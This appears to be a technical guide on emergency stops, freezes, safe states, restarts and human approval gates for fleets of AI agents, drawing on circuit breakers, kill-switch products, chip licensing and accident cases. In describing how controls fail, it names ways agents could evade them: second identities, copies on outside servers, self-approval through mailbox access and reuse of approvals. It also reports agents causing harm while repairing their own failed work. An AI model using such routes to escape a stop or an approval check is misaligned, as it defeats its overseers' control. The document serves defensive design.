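A market-wide circuit breaker is the closest thing in finance to a global freeze, because it stops every trader at once. US exchanges adopted the first ones in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading halts when the S&P 500 share index falls to any of three set levels below the previous day's close.

| Level | Fall in the index | Halt |
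|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 13% | 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 20% | The rest of the day, whenever it happens |

The exchanges needed several attempts to arrive at these numbers. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the first trigger was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index. That was a 12% fall in 1988 but only 4.5% by 1996, because share prices had risen. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, and in October 1997 a fall of 4.5% set it off. They then switched to percentages starting at 10%, which was too high to be triggered by a sudden 9% crash in May 2010. A deployer's triggers can go out of date in the same way. A rule that freezes the fleet at 1,000 payments an hour may suit 200 agents but halt 2,000 on an ordinary morning.

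The index first reached the present thresholds in March 2020, when it fell 7% on four days within two weeks. Trading stopped in more than 9,000 shares and related securities and in about 900,000 series of options. But some options markets reacted late, and the exchanges had to nullify about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. If an agent makes payments after a freeze begins, a bank is unlikely to cancel them as readily as the exchanges nullified those trades.

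On March 16 trading halted one second after the market opened, before most of the index's shares had completed their opening auction, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The working group, made up of exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator and industry advisers, nevertheless concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. The SEC agreed that the halts had done no apparent harm, but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, leaving little earlier trading for comparison, and share prices usually become steadier during the morning even without a halt.

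The best-known side effect of a circuit breaker is the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it starts, and their selling pushes the price down to the trigger. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold, making a halt more likely, and found support for it in market data. China in January 2016 is often cited as an example. Its new circuit breakers halted trading when the market fell 5% and again at 7%. Both were triggered on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the system.

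Most of the evidence from March 2020 suggests otherwise. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The working group noted that the index fell further after each halt, with the day's largest losses between 8% and 12.2%, but found no sign that the 13% trigger was pulling it down. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility was higher right after trading resumed but that the overall effect was stabilizing. Four halts in one crisis are too few to settle the question, and China's first trigger was closer to everyday price movements and only two percentage points from its second.

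Something similar could happen with agents. If staff know that the fleet will freeze once its payments reach $1 million in a day, they may push urgent bills through early, and the total will reach the limit sooner. No study of agents appears to have tested this.

### Products sold as kill switches

Several software companies now sell emergency stops for agents, and almost all the evidence for them comes from those companies. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, claims in a blog post that its Agent Kill Switch can stop a request, a session, an agent instance or an entire tenant (one customer's section of a shared system). The company also claims that quarantining an agent closes "every path forward" by blocking its traffic at all model proxies, the gateways between agents and models.

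MuleSoft's manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a more limited feature, which works only on gateways that customers run themselves. An administrator has to apply the kill-switch policy to each model proxy separately, and an agent keeps its access through any proxy without the policy. The policy recognizes an agent by exactly matching an identifier in its credentials, so an agent with a second identity could continue under that one. A person must also review the flagged activity and order the quarantine, which adds delay.

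Blocking only an agent's access to its model does not stop tool calls it has already issued, and CrowdStrike's AI kill switch has this limit for now. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the first version blocks model access through a gateway, while controls on devices, cloud systems and identities are still in development. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the product as a foundation for coordinated containment.

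The name "kill switch" also covers quite different functions. In ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), the kill switch detects triggers that keep starting an agent on the same records and can disable those triggers once they pass a threshold. That prevents new runs and saves money, but it does not freeze a compromised fleet, as a buyer might expect. Buyers should ask any vendor which actions still go through after a stop.

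### Chips that need a renewed license

A freeze can stop agents at more than one firm by cutting off the computing power they run on. Suspending a cloud account or cutting a building's power may also stop unrelated work. Some researchers propose building a lease into the chips, much like Nitzberg's keep-alive signal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses that unlock a fixed amount of computation. When a chip uses up its license, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains another.

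Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Petrie chose expiring licenses because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A renewal works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once.
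2. The chip's owner passes the number to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
3. The authorizer returns a license for that number, signed with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 chip.

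A license of this kind takes far too long to expire to stop a runaway invoice agent. Petrie suggests that licenses last for days, so that a broken network connection does not disable legitimate chips. At a combined 600 actions a minute, the firm's 200 agents could take about 2.6 million actions in three days. The allowance is also measured in operations rather than hours, so a chip running at a tenth of its full speed could run ten times as long on the same license.

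The authorizer's keys would be a serious weakness. Someone who stole them could issue unlimited licenses, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches, backups in several places and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign.

Shutting down chips to stop agents also stops other software running on them. An earlier version by Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), aims only to enable or disable whole chips, not to control what they run, so a hospital's image-analysis software would stop along with any agent on the same chips. That version would use firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, and was meant to be ready within a year, possibly as an update to chips already sold. Petrie later judged firmware more vulnerable to physical attack than dedicated circuits.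 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as still largely theoretical, and notes that new chips take years to design and even longer to replace old ones.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how a national regulator or treaty body could use such licenses as a "pause button" for large-scale AI development. Manufacturers would probably have to be forced to include the feature. The licenses could stop a deployer's agents without its consent, much as an outage of its own control service would, but for longer.

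### Copies on other people's machines

A freeze only reaches systems that the people imposing it control. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but this does not affect copies that other people already hold. A cloud company can suspend accounts, but this does not stop agents running on privately owned machines, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that customers can also move to providers in less regulated countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how widely AI could spread before a global off switch became infeasible.

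If one of the firm's agents has been copied to a stranger's server, the firm may be unable to stop the program but can still revoke its credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a service will refuse the copy only after it has been notified of the revocation. The firm therefore has to contact the bank, the email provider and every other service that accepted the agent's credentials. A copy that has opened its own accounts or found someone else's keys can continue to act through those.

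## Reaching a safe state and starting again

A halt or freeze can leave work half done even when it takes full effect. An agent may have debited one account without crediting another, or left a robot arm holding a load over a walkway. The deployer then has to bring the stopped system to a *safe state*, in which it does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous unfinished. The EU's AI Act also uses this term.

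### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains for the company's robot arms. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest in a controlled way and then removes power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on.

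Industrial controls maker Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop and bases the choice of category on a risk assessment of the machine. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by sensor maker wenglor, category 2 may not be used to shut a machine down in an emergency.

An agent's equivalent of power is its ability to act, which depends on a running program and working credentials.

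| Category | Stopping a machine | Stopping an agent | Main risk for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill the program and revoke its credentials at once | Work stays half done |
| 1 | Slow to a stop, then cut the power | Refuse new work, finish the clean-up, then revoke the credentials | The clean-up does harm or takes too long |
| 2 | Slow to a stop, keep the power on | Hold the agent at the gateway, with its session and credentials intact | One mistaken command sets it going again |

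Temporal, whose software runs long multi-step tasks called workflows, offers equivalents of the first two. Temporal's *Cancellation* explains that terminating a workflow stops it immediately, before its code can respond, while canceling lets the code clean up first. Temporal recommends canceling unless the workflow is stuck. That is good advice for ordinary faults, but an attacker who controls an agent could use the clean-up time, so a compromised agent needs a category 0 stop, with other software doing any clean-up.

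Terminating software is also less final than cutting a motor's power. According to a reply on Temporal's user forum, under the question *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server does not notify the worker machines when it terminates a workflow, so tasks already running on them continue. The enforcement layer still has to block whatever those tasks try to do.

### When the fastest stop does harm

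A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order, because an abrupt stop can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Plants also do not rely on automatic shutdown alone, because each layer of protection covers failures that the others may miss. Perez lists three other layers: the operator's response to an alarm, relief valves and physical containment.

A system that has stopped safely may not stay safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it. The train therefore also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That locomotive caught fire during the night, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and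 the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down an AI agent can create the same danger if equipment depends on the agent's regular commands to stay safe.

In another accident, a vehicle caused harm by moving to a condition its designers considered safe. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

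| Time after the taxi hit the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Impact at 18.6 mph; a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect, with the maneuver already under way |
| 8.8 seconds | The taxi comes to rest |

The software ended the maneuver early because it detected wheel slip, without recognizing that someone was trapped. If the maneuver had continued, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

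Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the decision to the collision detection software. The software classified the crash as a side impact and commanded the taxi to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still. The recall covered 950 units. NHTSA wrote in its acknowledgment of the recall that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

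The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition, not necessarily the least risky one. A stopped taxi blocks traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier strandings may have influenced the design. Even so, Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified after a collision. An agent's deployer could make a similar mistake by letting a rollback start automatically before anyone has established what the agent did.

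### Halting a transfer of 500 customer records

Suppose an agent is moving 500 customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting the originals as it goes. A halt takes effect after it has copied 310 records and deleted 120 of their originals.

| Number of records | In the old database | In the new database |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | No | Yes |
| 190 | Yes | Yes |
| 190 | Yes | No |

Every record still exists, but the old database holds only 380 and the new one 310. A billing program that reads the old database would miss 120 customers.

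These counts may be slightly wrong. If the agent issued one more copy command just before the halt and received no reply, the new database may or may not contain that record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares blind retry, which can create a duplicate, with reconciliation, which treats the outcome as unknown until there is evidence from the service. Staff should therefore make both databases read-only and compare them record by record before changing anything. They then have four choices.

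| Choice | Operations | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 190 copies, 380 deletions | The halt had nothing to do with the transfer |
| Reverse completely | 120 copies back, 310 deletions | The new database should not hold the data |
| Restore the old database only | 120 copies back | The copies are accurate, but the cause is still unclear |
| Hold for a person | None | The copies may be damaged, or evidence is at risk |

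Finishing is easier if the operations are *idempotent*, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. "Set customer 4711's record to these values" is idempotent, but "Add a customer with these values" is not, because running it twice creates two customers. With idempotent operations, a script can process all the remaining originals without knowing where the agent stopped. It should still check each record in the new database for edits, because copying the original again could overwrite them with older values.

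Reversing relies on compensating actions, which undo the effects of earlier ones. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* describes a chain of steps across several services. If one step fails, compensating transactions undo the completed ones. Separate Microsoft guidance adds that this requires undoing the changes in every data store involved, and that restoring the original state may not be the right approach. In the example, restoring a week-old backup would bring back the 120 deleted records but lose any address a customer had changed since. Copying the records back from the new database would keep those changes.

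Restoring only the old database is probably best in most cases, because it deletes nothing and leaves the decision about the 310 copies for later. It fails if the agent damaged the records while copying them, for example by cutting off long names. In that case, the only intact versions of the 120 deleted records are in a backup.

The designer could have avoided most of this trouble by having the agent copy and check all 500 records before deleting any. A halt at any point during the copying would then have left the old database complete.

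### Letting the agent repair its own work

Restarting the agent and telling it to sort out the records can cause further harm. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied what agents do after their code fails partway through a series of changes in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They compared the apps' databases before and after each failure and at the end of the run. In 30 of 143 cases with a clear outcome, the agent went on to do harm that remained at the end. After weighting the sample, they estimate the rate at about 25%. In 20 of the 30 cases the agent repeated something it had already done, in four it deleted existing data, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

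The usual protection against repeated operations is to give each one an identifier. If the service receives the same identifier again, it returns the stored result instead of acting twice. In a pilot with 17 cases, this did not measurably reduce harm, because the model gave the repeated operation a new identifier. Recognizing repeats by content would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But it would also have matched changes the task required in 30 cases, such as putting a product back in the cart after a rejected order.

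The failures in this study were ordinary coding errors rather than halts. Most cases involved one shopping app, and only 9 of the 200 sampled used models from 2026, so current agents may do better. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found a related weakness in web-browsing agents. When users changed their instructions during a task, even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions.

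A conventional script is a safer way to repair the customer records. It can build each identifier from the transfer number and the customer number, so the same operation always gets the same identifier.

### Effects that nobody can undo

A compensating action adds a new event without erasing the original one, so some effects remain.

| Effect | Possible compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
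| A copied record | Delete the copy | Knowledge or further copies held by anyone who saw it |
| A deleted record | Restore it from another copy | Loss of changes made since that copy |
| A payment | Ask the recipient or bank to return it | The loss, if they refuse or the money is gone |
| An email | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient learned or did |
| A leaked key | Cancel the key | Anything someone did with it first |
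| A physical movement | Move the object back | Injury or breakage |

If the new database sent a welcome email to each of the 310 customers, reversing the agent's actions cannot recall those emails. If the database belonged to an outsider, deleting the copies would not undo the disclosure. Qin and colleagues point out that blocking a software message leaves no physical trace, whereas a robot may already have dropped something or hit someone. Their robot control layer recovered in 90.7% of simulated cases, but a simulation can reset an object that would have broken in reality.

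### What to save before the shutdown

Investigators need to know what the agent did and why, and whoever repairs its work needs to know what is still pending. The deployer should save:

- the enforcement layer's log, along with the agent's own log for comparison;
- the agent's memory, including its current prompt and any notes it wrote for later use;
- calls without a confirmed result, scheduled jobs and sub-agents, with their identifiers;
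- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and rules in use at the time.

Some of this exists only while the program is running, so a category 0 stop may destroy it. If the agent runs on a virtual machine, staff can cut its network connection, pause the machine, copy its memory and then shut it down. If the network was the agent's only way to act, it can do no outside harm while they make the copy. There may be no time for this when an agent is attached to equipment, so its deployer should save the important information elsewhere as the agent runs.

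Whether an agent can continue its work can also depend on what was stored outside the running program. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), agents could resume after a brief interruption if their tools supported resuming. If the program had lost its state, they also needed a copy of that state stored elsewhere. The experiments tested only these failures, so the results do not guarantee recovery from others.

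Saved information is useful only if it reaches the people making decisions. The contractors who monitored Cruise's taxis apparently knew about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team didn't establish it from the contractors' data until more than six hours after the crash. Koopman also found no mention of a methodical plan for preserving evidence, such as the vehicle's configuration and communication logs, beyond downloading its data.

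### Keeping dependent services running

Stopping an agent does not repair the damage it has caused, and it leaves the agent's work undone. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity takes days to return. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a forced shutdown of AI systems could also disrupt ordinary firms' daily operations, and that firms need a plan for it.

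The fallback for the invoice agent is for staff to pay bills by hand. They need their own access to the bank and a current list of bills that does not depend on the agent. They probably cannot do all of the agent's work. If it handles 300 invoices a day and a person needs five minutes for each, doing them all by hand takes 25 hours of work. If 40 are due that day, paying only those takes three hours and 20 minutes.

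Programs that rely on the agent also need a signal that it has stopped. If the gateway answers a request with "payment refused", a purchasing program may cancel the order, whereas "payments suspended" would let it wait. During the record transfer, the billing program could find all 500 customers by looking for each one in the old database and then in the new one.

A fallback designed for a component that stops responding can fail if the component sends wrong responses instead. In October 2025, a fault in a database service disrupted many services of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that the company's customer support site switched to another region as planned. The site could keep working if a component that supplied account information failed to respond, but the component sent invalid responses, and the site locked out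 legitimate users.

### How a restart goes wrong

The AWS disruption also shows that recovery can take much longer than the original fault. AWS fixed the database service after about two and a half hours, but launches of new virtual machines did not return to normal until more than 11 hours later. The system that managed the physical servers held a lease on each one, and many leases had expired during the fault. When the system tried to renew them, the work took so long that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming requests, restarted selected machines to clear their queues, and relaxed the limits hours later.

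A fleet of agents can build up a similar backlog. If work keeps arriving during a freeze, the time needed to clear the backlog is

(arrival rate × length of freeze) ÷ (capacity − arrival rate).

Suppose a firm's 200 agents normally take 600 actions a minute and can take at most 720. After a six-hour freeze, 216,000 actions are waiting. New work still arrives at the normal rate, which leaves 120 actions a minute for the backlog, so clearing it takes 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours. Discarding outdated work shortens this time. Raising the firm's safety limits would also shorten it, but would weaken the firm's controls just after an emergency.

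Scheduled jobs can add a sudden burst of work after a restart. According to Kubernetes' *CronJob*, the official guide to scheduled jobs on the system that Narasimha's agents manage, lifting a suspension immediately schedules the jobs missed during it, unless they have a deadline for starting late. If each of the 200 agents has a scheduled payment run, all of them could start paying at once. But if a schedule without a deadline has missed more than 100 start times, Kubernetes logs an error and does not start the job. A job that runs every minute would miss that many in under two hours.

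Controllers for large electric motors normally keep a motor off after a power failure until someone resets it. If someone orders an emergency freeze of a fleet of agents, it should likewise stay in force until an authorized person lifts it, though agents can resume by themselves after a brief outage of the control service.

Restarting an agent from saved memory may bring back the original fault. If a malicious instruction in an invoice caused the fault, that instruction may still be in the agent's notes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that a restored agent may also repeat external actions it took after the save, unless the system recorded them separately. Investigators should keep the full memory, but the new agent should receive only the parts someone has checked.

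The old agent may still be active when its replacement starts. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in the servers that run models. Its system, RETIRE, withdraws the old run's permission to produce output before a new run takes over, then identifies which finished work the new run can safely reuse. In replays of recorded interruptions of coding agents, RETIRE let no outdated output through.

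Restoring credentials can also leave agents with more access than they had before the emergency. A firm that canceled dozens of keys during a freeze may be tempted to restore them all from a backup, including keys nobody needs, or to issue one administrator key to get the agents working quickly. New keys should start with only the permissions needed for the next stage of the restart.

### A restart procedure

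Aviation has a well-developed procedure for returning a stopped system to service. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. It let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing. In November 2020 it lifted the order but required specific corrections to each aircraft before it flew again. The grounding order had set no return date. The return depended on proof that the risk had been removed, and it did not have to wait for the accident investigation to finish.

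A deployer could follow the same principle:

1. Name one person, and a deputy, who can authorize the restart. Neither should have targets that depend on a quick return, and the enforcement layer should reject a resume command without one of their signatures.
2. Confirm that the old agents have stopped, and settle every pending call.
3. Find the cause and repair it on every agent that shares it.
4. Replay the events that led to the halt, and have someone outside the repair team check the result.
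5. Discard expired jobs and spread out the start times of the rest.
6. Issue new credentials with limited permissions.
7. Bring the agents back in stages, as Anthropic did with the models it withdrew in June 2026.

Cruise's experience supports the third step. All 950 units had the same defect, but Cruise kept driverless taxis on the road for about three weeks after the crash. It later tested the repair against the original crash and reported that a taxi with the new software would have stayed still. It installed the update on its supervised test fleet first and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before restarting that service. NHTSA closed the investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had since stopped operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

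The invoice agent's staged return might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Process old invoices with no connection to the bank | It handles the original problem and a sample of ordinary invoices correctly |
| Drafting | Read current invoices and draft payments | Staff can explain every draft over two working days |
| Sign-off | Make payments that a person has approved | 300 payments without a fault |
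| Low limit | Pay up to $500 without approval | Two weeks in which the bank statement matches the gateway's log |
| Normal service | Pay within its usual limits | Routine monitoring continues |

A run of 300 payments without a fault gives about 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%, if the payments are independent and similar to future ones. A rule of thumb puts this upper limit at 3 divided by the number of trials. The run is weak evidence about rarer faults. If the original problem affected one payment in 1,000, an unrepaired agent would still have a 74% chance of making 300 payments without a fault (0.999^300). Replaying the original problem is therefore the more important test for rare faults. If the fault reappears at any stage, the gateway should hold the agent again while staff look for the cause they missed.

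## How human sign-off on an escalated action works

During a staged restart, a person approves every payment the invoice agent makes. Few firms could spare the staff for that in normal service, so they need a rule for choosing which actions are worth a person's time. An action that the rule sends to a person is an *escalated action*, and the enforcement layer holds it until someone with the right authority approves it.

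### Which actions go to a person

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the rule in one line. An action goes to a person if

p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B.

Here p is the estimated probability that the action succeeds, τ is the lowest acceptable value of p, and B is the amount the agent may spend by itself. If B is $2,000, a $40,000 payment to a supplier meets two of the conditions, because it exceeds B and the bank may be unable to get the money back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds sensitivity as a criterion. Opening every employee's salary record costs nothing and leaves nothing to reverse, so only a rule about sensitivity would require human sign-off for it.

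Under the one-line rule, an action that nobody thought to list as irreversible goes ahead if it is cheap and looks likely to succeed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the opposite default. The gateway first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. Using a newly added tool therefore requires approval until someone lists it as safe. This default produces more approval requests, and people who receive too many tend to approve them by reflex.

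The probability p is a weak point because it often comes from the model whose judgment is in doubt. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) rely on the model even more, letting the agent consult the firm's rules before each important action and decide whether to proceed, correct itself or escalate. They argue that this produces more consistent compliance than outside enforcement, but accept that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs and that malicious text can manipulate it. An agent's doubts are a good reason to escalate an action, but the gateway should still hold actions under its own rules even when the agent is confident.

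Some systems add up several risk factors instead. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe a business platform that scores each task as

R = 0.35 × operation + 0.25 × objects + 0.25 × cross-domain + 0.15 × failures.

The score assigns the operation 0 for reading, 0.3 for a single change, 0.7 for a batch of changes and 1 for the most severe kind. Its other terms cover the number of records affected, whether the task crosses organizational boundaries, and how often similar tasks failed in the past 30 days. Pan and Hou set the weights using 120 expert-labeled tasks. The score helps determine how much other AI models check a task, while a separate risk check at the gateway calls in a person.

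A single $40,000 payment scores little more than 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.1, well below the 0.25 limit for the lightest checking. A $40 payment scores the same, since the formula includes neither the amount nor irreversibility. The platform does have a second model review every change at least once. But the printed rule, taken literally, requires only that one review for batch changes too, though Pan and Hou mean them to get the fullest checks. More generally, low marks on several factors in a weighted sum can offset one very high mark, whereas joining conditions with "or" lets a single serious factor trigger sign-off.

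Narasimha gives a concrete policy for agents that manage servers. The policy sorts tools by what they can do and which environment they do it in. Programmers test changes in the development environment and rehearse releases in staging, while customers use production.

| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read data) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
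| Propose (draft a change or preview it) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and applies the change |
| Act (make a change) | Automatic | Notify a person | Approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Approval | Approval | Refused |

Approvers at the gateway cannot authorize a deletion in production, because the backup rules would still block it. Narasimha also recommends a "propose" version of every "act" tool. For example, the invoice agent could draft a batch of payments for a clerk to release at the bank, so the agent would not need the power to make payments.

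The policy must return an unambiguous decision to the gateway. In Narasimha's sample code, the policy returns two fields for a restart that needs approval, "allow" and "approval", both set to true. A gateway that read only the "allow" field would forward the restart without human approval. Returning a single value of allow, hold or refuse is safer. Tallam likewise argues that a yes-or-no decision is too limited for agents and adds outcomes such as escalating an action or deferring it until a condition holds.

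According to the Singapore Consensus, deployers can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The more a bad action could lose, the longer the record of reliability needs to be. Suppose each sign-off costs $10 in staff time and delay, and a bad payment loses the full amount. If the approver catches every bad payment, sign-off on $40,000 payments is worthwhile when more than 0.025% of them are bad. By the statistical rule of three, a firm would need about 12,000 consecutive payments without a fault to be 95% confident that the rate is below that. For $400 payments, the threshold is 2.5%, and the firm would need about 120.

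### One payment of $40,000

Suppose the invoice agent asks to pay a supplier $40,000. No rule forbids the payment, but it exceeds the agent's limit, so the gateway holds the call. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system then saves a snapshot of the tool's name, its inputs, the records they refer to and the risk assessment. It notifies the approver and tells the agent that the call is waiting and about how long the wait will be. The agent can work on other invoices in the meantime.

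The snapshot must remain available after the program that made it stops. Pan and Hou's platform keeps a held task in permanent storage in a "pending approval" state, so the task is still waiting after a restart. If the hold existed only in memory, a crash could lose the request, or a recovery routine could retry the call without waiting for approval.

Narasimha's gateway shows the approver the requester's identity, the reason for the request, the exact inputs and a preview of the effects. For this payment, the preview could show the account number, the bank's name for the account holder, and whether the firm has paid that account before. The gateway should build the preview from the saved call and the firm's own records, because a forged invoice that has misled the agent will also distort the agent's explanation of why the payment is due.

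The approver then signs in to a service that the agent has no credential for. If the firm accepted approvals by email, an agent with access to the approver's mailbox could approve its own request. *AgenticOS* (2026) calls for an identifiable person behind each high-risk decision and for a record of the result, who gave it, what it covered and which version of the policy applied. If the whole finance team shared a login, the record would not show which person gave the result.

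After approval, the gateway loads the saved call instead of asking the model to write it again, because the model might produce a different amount. The approval is a single-use permit. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, a permit must match the exact operation and inputs, and it counts as used even if the tool then fails. A failed payment therefore needs a new approval. This is inconvenient when the bank's service is merely down, but it prevents an automatic retry from paying twice.

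*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a permit could be used more than once when many attempts arrived together. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same permit ran at once, and exactly one succeeded. The design requires the system to make the final check, mark the permit as used and carry out the action in one indivisible step. The test could do this because it kept its permits in one program's memory and triggered only a test effect. A deployer's gateway and its bank have separate databases, so the gateway can mark the permit as used and then lose contact before the bank replies. Before anyone approved a second attempt, staff would have to ask the bank whether the $40,000 had left the account.

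If the approver refuses, the gateway returns the reason to the agent, which can pass it on to the employee who asked for the payment.

### Why an approval covers one exact call

Narasimha's gateway ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its inputs. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. If the agent submits the payment again for $44,000, or to another account, the hashes no longer match and the gateway finds no approval. Without this link, an agent could get approval for a harmless call and use it for a harmful one.

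The gateway has to put the inputs in a standard form before calculating the hash, or "40000" and "40,000.00" would count as different payments. The inputs must also be complete. If the call is "pay supplier 118" and the payment tool looks up the account number later, someone who edits the supplier's record after the approval can redirect the money without changing the hash. Wu and colleagues therefore rule out approving any call with a detail still to be filled in.

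Even a complete call can become wrong while it waits.

| Change after approval | Does a hash of the tool and inputs catch it? | What else the gateway needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the amount or account in the call | Yes | Nothing |
| Someone changes the supplier's stored account | Only if the call contains the account number | The account number in the call |
| A clerk pays the same invoice by hand | No | A check that the invoice is still unpaid |
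| The firm lowers its payment limit | No | The policy version, recorded with the approval |
| The agent submits the approved payment twice | No, the hashes are identical | A record that the permit is used |

Wu and colleagues attach all these facts to the decision and check them again at the moment of payment. Each required piece of evidence, such as a matching purchase order, is valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence, and only valid evidence counts toward approval. A department can add requirements to the firm's basic policy but cannot remove any. If a relevant fact or rule has changed, the old approval lapses and the system has to decide again, though it may still allow the payment.

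Strict rechecking can make approvals useless if the record contains too much. If it includes the firm's exact bank balance, for example, any other payment changes the balance and cancels the approval. Recording only that the balance covers the approved payment would avoid this. Rechecking also cannot establish that the evidence was true, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A forged invoice with a matching forged purchase order would pass each recheck.

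An approval also needs an expiry time, because no list of facts to recheck can cover everything that might change. Within a week of the approval, the supplier may go bankrupt or the goods may turn out to be faulty. For the $40,000 payment, the end of the banking day is a sensible limit. An approval to restart a failing program should probably last only a few minutes.

### When nobody answers

An approver's deadline for answering is separate from how long an approval lasts. A firm might send the $40,000 request to a deputy if it goes unanswered for two hours, and cancel it after one working day. The gateway should report a canceled request as "expired", not "refused", so that staff know nobody has ruled on the payment. It should also limit how often the agent can resubmit the same invoice, or the agent could keep asking until a tired approver says yes.

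Silence should never count as consent, because the gateway cannot distinguish an approver who agrees from one who has not read the request. If a firm has 20 escalated actions a day and 5% of the requests go unread, counting silence as consent would release an average of one unread action a day. An attacker could also wait for a holiday, when approvers are likely to be away. Under the rules of Wu and colleagues, missing evidence cannot support approval, and a missing answer should be treated the same way. An action that a firm is content to let proceed without an answer belongs in the "notify" category of Narasimha's table.

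Waiting for a reply can cause harm, such as when an agent asks to change the cooling of running equipment and nobody responds. The equipment should then use the same fallback as in a gateway outage rather than carry out the agent's proposed change.

### Plans, standing permissions and second signatures

Having a person approve each action gives the most control, but the Singapore Consensus regards this as impossible for long tasks. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, seven of 35 participants had users confirm, approve or revise actions. Some also added checks partway through longer tasks so that users could redirect the agent before it went far off course.

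| What the person approves | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One exact action | The approver knows the inputs | Takes the most time |
| A plan | Shows how the steps fit together | The final calls may differ from the plan |
| A class of actions | One decision covers many calls | The approver never sees the individual calls |
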